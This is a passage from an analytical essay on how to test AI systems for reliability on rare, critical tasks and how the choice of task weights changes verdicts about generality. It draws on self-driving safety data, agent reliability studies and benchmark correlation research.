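Few studies come close to this design. OpenAI's crisis tests included no ordinary conversations and no human responders. Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested neither common diseases nor doctors. A follow-up could add common diseases with little extra work, because the same 145 patients surely had common conditions too, and the models could try to identify those from the same notes. MAI-DxO was compared with humans on both of its sets, but one set is hard and the other typical, which isn't the same as rare and common.

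*RareAlert* (2026) is closer in one respect, because its pilot study gave language models 250 cases of rare disease together with 500 other cases and asked for a risk score for each patient. A test like this can measure how many rare diseases a model misses and how often it wrongly flags other patients. But estimating risk is easier than diagnosing, so a good result would show only that a model can identify patients who might have a rare disease.

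How rare a task is doesn't determine how critical it is. Many rare diseases develop over years, while heart attacks are common and can kill within the hour. A good study would therefore include urgent and non-urgent cases of both common and rare conditions. If a system did well with slow rare diseases and badly with heart attacks, its problem would be with urgent cases, and more training on rare diseases wouldn't fix it.

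## Whether long-tail reliability can be shown by testing

A study of rare diseases can include only the diseases its designers think of. Testing self-driving cars is difficult for the same reason, because every day the cars encounter situations that no engineer has listed. Much of the argument about testing the long tail therefore comes from people who work on these cars.

### The long-tail argument

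Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. The argument made by Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, has roughly four premises:

1. The number of unusual situations on the road is practically infinite.
2. Each one is so rare that it probably appears in neither the training data nor the tests.
3. Together they are common and dangerous enough to cause much of the serious harm.
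4. Training a car on one of them after a failure may not fix the problem, and does little about the rest.

If all four are true, a company can't make a car safe, or show that it is safe, just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them.

The first premise is easy to accept, because an unusual situation can consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data surely include people, poles and stop signs, but the car has to understand the combination, and a thousand familiar objects can form about 166 million different groups of three.

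To illustrate the second premise, Koopman points out that a million Powerball tickets probably wouldn't include a prize of $1 million or more. Someone who studied only those tickets would know nothing about the prizes people buy tickets for.

The third premise has the least support. Koopman gives examples of odd situations but doesn't measure how much harm they cause, and a slide in his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, so any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault counts as one, even a botched left turn on an ordinary afternoon. The argument needs the stronger claim that situations that are rare in the world cause much of the serious harm, and settling that requires data.

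### Two cars with the same record

Koopman uses two imaginary cars to show why the shape of the tail matters. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so each has about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles. Engineers fix each kind of surprise once they have seen it.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
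| Times each kind turns up in testing | About 10 | 0.01 on average |
| Share of kinds found | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

Before the fixes, the two cars have the same average failure rate, so any score based on that average would be the same for both. After the fixes, the first car is close to perfect, but the second has barely improved. The second car would need about 69 billion test miles to halve its rate of surprises. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million by June. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, covering 69 billion miles would take more than 300 years.

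The test records give some evidence of which kind of car one has. In the first car's log, nearly every kind of surprise appears several times. In the second's, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the share of one-offs to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. For the second car, the estimate is about 99%. So testing can show how much of the risk comes from situations nobody has seen yet, even though it can't show what those situations are.

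This works only if the engineers can decide when two surprises are of the same kind. A lane closed with cones and one closed with barrels might count as one kind or two, and if the categories are narrow enough, every surprise is unique. The grouping also has to reflect which surprises the same fix covers, so cones and barrels belong together if training on cones also teaches the car about barrels.

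### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, and Karpathy claims that each takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time may therefore reflect only a small part of the work needed for a product.

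His evidence is his own experience. He recalls getting through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years at Tesla, but gives no figures for the work each one took. If he isn't sure whether it was two or three, he can't really know that they took equal effort. He also mentions a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014, long before the service was widely available. That is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, since a car that failed on half its rides would still give a perfect one half the time. But it doesn't show how the work grows with each additional nine.

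In Koopman's example, each nine takes the same number of test miles if each car's surprises are all equally rare and every fix works. The first car gains a nine for every 230 million miles of testing, and the second for every 230 billion. But real surprises probably aren't all equally rare. Suppose 90% of a car's surprises are of the first car's kinds and 10% are of the second's. The first nine then takes about 0.7 billion miles and the next about 230 billion, because testing finds the more common kinds first. With a long tail, the claim that each nine takes constant work may therefore be optimistic, unless better tools such as simulators greatly reduce the work per mile of testing.

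Patel objected to Karpathy that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, much of which language models now have. Giving such a model a new kind of work, he said, might be more like moving a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take a decade. Karpathy doubted that the models already had so much of this and said they still had many gaps.

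This disagreement is largely about whether fixes and skills carry over to new situations. In Koopman's example, each fix removes one kind of surprise, whereas a car that understood why a road worker might hold a stop sign could handle thousands of situations. Waymo's safety data give Patel's comparison some support. In Atlanta, where its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles without a human driver, they had about 7 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 55 over the same distance. But Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that when one network learns the whole job of driving from examples, engineers struggle to tell which new examples would correct a recurring error.

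### What ten successes can show

Even when testers know about a rare task, they learn little from random tests about how reliably a system does it. A task that makes up 0.1% of cases will appear about 10 times in 10,000 random tests. Suppose the system succeeds all ten times. If its true failure rate on the task is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 26%. At the usual 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above 26%. A system that fails one time in five would still have an 11% chance of succeeding all ten times.

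With n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

where the approximation works well once n is above about 30. Showing that a rare task is reliable by random testing quickly becomes expensive:

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures | Random tests needed if the task is 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Above 26% | 10 | 10,000 |
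| Above 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | About 3 million |

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the weights. At the clinic, emergencies are 1% of cases, so 1,000 random tests would include about ten. If an assistant handled all ten correctly, its failure rate on emergencies could still be anywhere from zero to 26%. That range changes the total score by about a quarter of a point if cases are weighted by frequency, but by 16 points if they are weighted by frequency times harm. People who weight tasks by harm therefore need much more evidence about rare tasks than people who weight by frequency.

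### Testing rare cases on purpose

The remedy is to test rare types far more often than they occur, and then use their real weights to calculate the score. Suppose the clinic can afford 1,000 tests of assistant A. It could draw them at random, or it could set 250 of each of the four types:

| | 1,000 random cases | 250 cases of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies tested | About 10 | 250 |
| Typical error in the frequency-weighted score | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
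| Typical error in the harm-weighted score | 10 points | 2 points |

Testing equal numbers of each kind of case makes the harm-weighted score about five times as precise, while the frequency-weighted score loses almost no precision. But the clinic must still weight the results, because a plain average of all 1,000 would give A about 71% instead of 94%.

The 250 emergencies also have to resemble the ones patients bring. Tests on deliberately difficult cases, such as OpenAI's crisis conversations, don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. If the 250 cases are small variations on ten scripts, they provide little more evidence than ten cases would.

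Testers can't oversample a situation that nobody has thought of. Rare events are usually staged on private test tracks, which are safe but expensive, or in simulators, which are cheaper and can run far more tests. Koopman gives the same warning about both in his slides: "Only tests things you have thought of!" Generative AI could invent new combinations, and he expects this to help with some of the situations people have missed, but not to be enough.

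Random tests are still useful here because they include situations nobody imagined. If the clinic ran 10,000 random cases and saw no failures outside the types it had listed, it could conclude that unlisted types of failure occur in at most about 0.03% of cases. It still wouldn't know how bad those failures are. If each did as much harm as a missed emergency, they could add up to 0.3 units of harm per case, a fifth of the 1.5 units that assistant B already does. If each were ten times worse, they could do twice as much harm as all of B's known failures. A clinic therefore needs both staged tests of the dangers it knows about and a large random sample for the rest.

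### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Researchers have begun to test the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that first appeared in February and was later extended, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, trying every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the models' tools fail at random.

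They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from average success. For consistency, they took the success rate p on each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that always fails a task therefore counts as perfectly consistent on it, which makes sense for this measure because a user can learn to stop asking for that task.

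Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of new models, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and tiny on GAIA. The newest models were better at judging their average chance of success and broke fewer safety rules, but many still couldn't repeat their successes dependably. Most coped well when a tool failed, yet some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. A test with a single fixed wording would miss this kind of rare failure on a common task.

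The researchers left safety out of their overall score because they consider it a "tail phenomenon", which an average could hide. They treat it as a separate requirement, much as licensing exams treat critical errors. But their tests were too small to show that an agent meets a strict safety requirement. Even if none of the 130 airline runs (26 tasks, five runs each) contained a serious violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. An airline that handles a million requests a month would want to rule out far lower rates. The runs also covered only 26 different situations. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, though the newest models it includes, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

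Longer tasks give an agent more chances to run into something unusual. If the chance of this is 0.1% at each step, a task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one unusual event. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, as METR does for its time horizons. They ran each task several times, for 23,392 runs in all, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. From tasks of up to five minutes to tasks of two hours or more, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software work but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, so a tester who looked only at documents would have concluded that length hardly matters.

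Khanal and colleagues also cite a τ-bench result that shows failures clustering on particular tasks. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for only 25% of the tasks. If it had a 61% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, the second figure would be about 2%, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. This is encouraging for testers, because failures that recur on the same tasks are much easier to find than failures scattered at random.

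### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo has far more test data than any of these agents, and people still disagree about whether its cars are safe enough. The figures Waymo publishes cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
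|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| With serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| At intersections, with any injury | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear, with any injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco had the largest reduction, at 90%. There is therefore good evidence that the cars crash less than people do, but the size of the difference in a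 particular city depends heavily on which crashes and which human drivers the researchers count.

These data are also a partial check on the claim that strange situations cause most of the harm. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have are front-to-rear collisions, a very ordinary type. But the categories only describe how the vehicles hit each other, and a car hit from behind may have braked hard because of something odd in the road.

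On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In another incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents had led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May and that it brought them back gradually from late July. The new failures came after Waymo had made corrections. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

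The two sides assume different weights. Waymo's comparison is weighted by miles, with human crash rates adjusted to match how much its cars drive in each part of a city. It counts only harm that actually happened, so driving into a closure full of workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total. The DMV treats construction zones as something a car must handle, however rare they are and however well it drives elsewhere, and it also counts harm that could have happened. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* takes the same approach to emergencies. Officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and a company whose cars enter it can lose its permit.

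Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. If each entry into a construction zone had a 1% chance of causing a serious crash, it would take 5,500 entries to cancel out that benefit. Waymo's defenders could argue from this that the DMV's approach neglects total harm, but the DMV left the street service running, so it can keep that benefit without accepting the construction-zone risk. The ban should be judged by whether Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways, and the 82% figure doesn't show that because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. If Waymo is safer there, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents by putting passengers back in cars that people drive.

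Waymo already knew that construction zones were a problem, because they were the reason for the pause in May, and it could have staged them for testing. The November incidents are therefore better evidence that fixes can fail than that there will always be new surprises. They also suggest how Waymo could resume operations, since the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If Waymo's cars handled 299 varied, realistic closures without a mistake, that would rule out a failure rate above 1% for closures of that sort. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many closures the cars meet and how many people are working in them.

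Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant software changes make its past miles harder to interpret. This is a serious problem for measuring rare events. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over the roughly 50 million miles Waymo drove from April to June. If only those miles counted as evidence about the current software, and Waymo had no serious crashes in them, the data would establish only that it has at least 70% fewer than human drivers. Including older miles gives a more precise figure, but one that partly reflects earlier versions of the software.

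### Asking for help with surprises

People also face situations they have never seen, and they often cope by noticing that something is wrong and slowing down. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that self-driving cars need a way to detect surprises. If his second imaginary car detected 90% of surprises, whatever their kind, and handled those safely, its dangerous surprises would fall from one every million miles to one every 10 million. Finding and fixing surprises one at a time would take about 230 billion miles to achieve the same reduction.

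Testers can measure this skill without a complete list of surprises. They can use kinds of situation missing from the training data, as with invented diseases, and also count false alarms. The results would apply to other surprises only if the test situations were a fair sample of them, but finding a fair sample is easier than finding all 100,000.

Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents were more confident on tasks they got right than on tasks they got wrong. By this measure, recent models had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest had become worse. A model can correctly estimate that it is right 80% of the time without being able to identify which 20% of its answers are wrong, and it needs to identify those to decide when to ask for help.

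Waymo's cars can already contact remote staff when the driving software is uncertain, so its crash figures describe the cars and staff together. Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't viable for general use without such help and won't be for a long time. The car has to detect that it needs help, and the person may take tens of seconds to understand the scene. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels almost 1,000 feet in ten seconds, which could take it well into a construction zone before anyone answers.

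## How far the choice of weights changes the verdict

Even if testers knew exactly how well a system did every task, including the rare ones, they could still disagree about whether it was general. They might disagree about which of two systems is broader, how broad one system is, or whether it clears a threshold. Changing the weights can change one of these verdicts without changing another.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 under other weights

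In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, in ten domains. GPT-5 scored higher in seven and the same in the other three, which were long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed. No set of weights can therefore put GPT-4 ahead, though giving those three domains all the weight would produce a tie.

The scores themselves depend heavily on the weights:

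| Weight allowed for each domain | GPT-4's score | GPT-5's score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| 8 to 12% | 22 to 32% | 52 to 62% | 25 to 35 points |
| 5 to 20% | 14 to 43% | 41 to 76% | 16 to 46 points |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0 to 80% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 70 points |

In the third row, GPT-4's best score is higher than GPT-5's worst, but only because the two scores use different weights. When both models are scored with the same weights, GPT-5 leads by more than 15 points.

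If each domain may carry 5 to 20% of the weight, GPT-5's score can range from 41 to 76%, so the choice of weights decides whether it passes any threshold between those figures. With a threshold of 50%, for example, GPT-5 passes under equal weights but fails if storage carries more than 21% and the other nine domains share the rest equally. No weights in the 5 to 20% range would get it to 90%. Reaching 90% would require putting nearly all the weight on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. People who disagree about GPT-5's score can therefore still agree that it fails a demanding standard.

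### When the order is safe

Write p for one system's success rate on a task type and q for the other's. The first system's lead is

w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + … + wₙ(pₙ − qₙ)

If one system does at least as well as another on every type of task, no choice of weights can rank it lower, because weights can't be negative. Decision theorists call this dominance. The dominant system also can't rank lower when testers use a pass bar, since it passes everything the other one passes, or when they use a geometric mean.

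If each system is better at something, some weights favour one and some favour the other. Suppose the first system leads by an average of *a* points on some types of task and trails by an average of *b* points on the rest. It comes out ahead only if the types where it trails carry less than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the weight. This formula gives the limit of roughly 15% for the clinic's two assistants. Two people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on which system is better if their weights fall on the same side of the limit.

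The more task types a battery includes, the less often one system will dominate another by doing at least as well on all of them. If a newer model has a 95% chance of doing at least as well as an older one on each type, and the types are independent, it has a 60% chance of dominating on ten types but only a 0.6% chance on 100. A newer model can do worse than its predecessor on some tasks, as GPT-5.5 did on very hard medical cases. Broad categories can also hide a loss, since a model may improve in mathematics as a whole but get worse at geometry. A battery that covers the long tail will therefore seldom show one system dominating, so the ranking will usually depend at least partly on the weights.

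### When scores rise and fall together

Even when no system dominates, the weights can matter little if systems that do well on one task type tend to do well on the others. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a theorem about this in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) summarises the theorem as showing that almost all weighted totals of the same variables correlate highly under common circumstances. Psychologists including Robyn Dawes and Howard Wainer later argued that equal weights are often good enough for prediction.

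An extreme case shows why. Two testers share a battery of n task types, but each gives equal weight to half of them and ignores the half that the other one uses. If scores on every type have the same spread and every pair of types has correlation r, the two testers' totals have the correlation

r ÷ [r + 2(1 − r)/n]

With 12 types and r = 0.79, the correlation between the testers' scores is 0.96, so they would rank systems almost identically even though they share no tasks. The correlation falls to 0.82 when r = 0.43 and to 0.40 when r = 0.1. More types raise it, as long as r is above zero.

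Rozeboom, a psychologist at the University of Alberta, pointed out that such results assume idealised sets of variables, and that it was less clear what happens when their structure is complex. A rare, critical task could easily break the pattern. Suppose one tester weights all 12 types equally, while another gives 63% to emergencies, as the clinic's harm weights did, and splits the rest equally among the other 11. If scores on emergencies correlate at 0.79 with scores on each other type, the two testers' totals correlate at 0.96. If emergency scores are unrelated to the others, the correlation between the totals drops to 0.55.

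High correlations also show only that the ranking of systems stays similar. Giving emergencies more weight still lowers the score of any system that is weak at them, and that score may drop below a threshold.

### Correlations among AI benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, AI models' scores rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found much the same for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75%, but it also used Artificial Analysis data, so its support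 is only partly independent. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no drop. Two models released in the same month don't differ in release date, so weights probably matter more in choosing between them than a correlation of 0.79 suggests.

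The correlations may also have weakened over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), whose preliminary figures Reynolds cites, tracked four benchmarks across successive generations of models. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This fall is suggestive at best, because the later group has only four models, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhu's much larger sample shows that strong correlations still existed in 2026, at least across models of very different ages.

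One number also misses some consistent differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale that predicts most of their benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at handling images. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics and is common among Claude models. Zhu tested how well the other benchmarks predicted a model's results on four tests of economically valuable work. A plain average explained 77% of the variation and three separate factors explained 81%, a small gain that disappeared with some statistical methods.

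None of this is much evidence about rare, critical tasks, because the benchmarks include hardly any. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions, and professional or agent work. Krakauer's are mostly school-style questions, mathematics and programming. Such studies also need results from many models on each benchmark. Zhu required at least 60, which a specialised test of emergencies would seldom have. The best evidence on such tasks is still OpenAI's update to how GPT-5 handles psychosis and mania, which suggests that at least one critical skill can improve separately from the rest. To find out how common this is, someone would have to test dozens of models on both the usual benchmarks and several kinds of rare emergency.

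### Broad batteries and unstable rankings

A test of generality should include very different tasks, but models' rankings are more likely to differ across such tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured the consequences on 18 benchmarks. They treated each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which normally doesn't change how models rank on that task.

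Such a change can still alter the overall ranking. Suppose model X scores 90% on a set of yes-or-no questions and 60% on a second task, while model Y scores 70% and 75%. X leads on average, by 75% to 72.5%. If half the answers to the yes-or-no questions become random, X's expected score on them falls to 70% and Y's to 60%. X is still ahead on that task, but Y now leads overall, by 67.5% to 65%. Halving the gap between the models on the first task has the same effect on their order as halving the task's weight. A task's influence on a ranking therefore depends on how widely scores on it vary as well as on its stated weight, and a task on which every model scores about 96% has almost no influence.

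Ranking models by how often they beat one another avoids this problem, but adding a model can then change how the others rank. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two of three models tie with ten wins each over nine tasks. When a fourth model joins, one of the tied models leads the other by 19 wins to 16, although the order of the original three on each task hasn't changed.

Across Zhang and Hardt's benchmarks, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more such changes could alter the overall ranking. They searched for the most damaging changes, so their results show how far a ranking can move, not how far it usually does. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the trade-off should apply to newer ones too, because changing the weights in an average can reorder models only when the tasks rank them differently.

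*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) seems to point the other way. Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed about 30,000 attempts at tasks by AI agents, each made up of a model and a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. They rated each ranking's reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks of the same sort. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which should also stay the same with a different scaffold, scored 0.15 to 0.84.

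Adding more tasks of the same kind, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because the same few scaffolds would still favour the same models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, whereas the full set costs over $47,000.

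More diverse batteries produce less stable rankings in one study and more reliable rankings in the other, but the studies measure different things. Zhang and Hardt measure how much a ranking can change when someone alters the battery, while Hardy and colleagues measure how well it predicts the order of models on further benchmarks. A narrow battery can give the same ranking every time and still predict poorly how models will rank on other tasks, so its stability is little reason to trust it as a test of generality.

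Hardy and colleagues' measure of reliability also treats a model's weakness specific to one benchmark as noise to be averaged out over the others. That is sensible for predicting how the model will do on a typical new benchmark, but wrong for someone who gives emergencies most of the weight, because a weakness specific to emergencies is the result that matters most to them. They also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so an evaluation reliable enough to pick the better of two agents may not be reliable enough to show that either meets a threshold.

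### Work tasks weighted by GDP

A reanalysis of GDPval shows how much weights can matter on a real benchmark. In *Joules-to-GDP*, a study mainly of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) argue that counting GDPval's 220 published tasks equally reflects how OpenAI sampled them, five per occupation, rather than the size of each sector. So they weighted each of the nine sectors by its share of GDP and divided that weight among the sector's occupations by number of workers. They left wages out because the dollar value of each task already includes them. Sales and management each get about 20% of the weight, and legal work gets 1.5%.

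Their results for GLM 5.2, an open model, make it possible to compare the two sets of weights. Its success rate here is the share of tasks on which an AI judge rated its work at least as good as an expert's:

| | Equal weight per task | GDP weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 occupations | 58% | 58% |
| The three healthcare occupations | 53% | 28% |

The total hardly changes because gains in some fields cancel losses in others. The healthcare figure falls by almost half with GDP weights because registered nurses, who far outnumber nurse practitioners and pharmacists, account for roughly four fifths of it. GLM 5.2 succeeded on only one of five tasks for registered nurses, compared with four of five for nurse practitioners and three of five for pharmacists. One more success on a registered nurse's task would have raised the healthcare figure by about 16 points, so it is too imprecise to show how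 good the model is at healthcare. But the drop does show that the total can stay stable while its parts change a lot. Weighting tasks by time had similarly moved individual occupations up and down the exposure rankings.

Of the five models tested, GLM 5.2 produced the most dollar value with either set of weights. GPT-OSS 120B produced more than Gemma 4 31B when tasks counted equally, but slightly less with GDP weights ($39.73 per task against $41.38). *StoreBench* showed the same pattern.

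Whether GLM 5.2 can do "most" of this work depends on which experts it has to match, and hardly at all on the choice between equal and GDP weights. When Zeinali and colleagues compared it with experts who had used AI themselves, it matched or beat them only about half as often, which puts its overall rate near 30%. These results are also uncertain because the judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked.

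### Profiles, ranges and fixed weights

One remedy is to publish the whole profile of scores and let readers apply their own weights. Zhu favours reporting benchmarks separately because a single index misses some useful information. With a profile, anyone can check whether one system matches or beats another on every task type, and a zero for long-term memory stays visible. But the tester gives no verdict. Most readers will want one, and many will average the scores, which brings back equal weights. A profile also needs more testing to be precise. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over 50 task types, each type gets 20. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would typically score about 9 percentage points too high or too low on each type, so some apparent strengths and weaknesses would be luck.

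Testers can instead report the range of scores over a stated set of weights, as in the table for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This takes no extra testing and shows whether a claim depends on the weights. But someone still has to choose the limits on the weights, which largely determine how wide the range is. GPT-5 always stays above 50% if each domain's weight is between 8 and 12%, but it may not if the limits are 5 and 20%. The ends of a range can also come from weights that nobody would defend. If someone drew the ten weights at random, with every combination equally likely, GPT-5's score would typically fall within about 9 points of 57%, so scores near 0 or 100% would be very unusual. A more informative range would use a few weightings that people argue for, such as frequency, value, equal weights and harm, as in the clinic example.

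Fixing the weights before testing gives a single clear answer and stops a developer from choosing whichever weights suit its model. But it can also make the verdict depend on a fraction of a point, as a threshold fixed in advance did in Zhu's own study. Zhu required that adjusting for release date lower the main factor's share by at least 15 points. The drop was 14.9, so he reported a failure, although two other reasonable versions of the analysis gave 16.5 and 24.1. Developers can also use fixed weights to work out where extra training will raise the score most, and the weights may be badly chosen or go out of date.

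Testers can combine these methods by announcing the main weights, the permitted range of weights and the threshold in advance, then publishing the profile with the results. If all the permitted weights put the system's score on the same side of the threshold, people who accept the range can agree on the verdict without agreeing on the weights. If the scores fall on both sides, as GPT-5's do with a threshold of 50%, the tester can report only which weights would make the system count as general. This doesn't give a yes or no, but it is more accurate than a single percentage.
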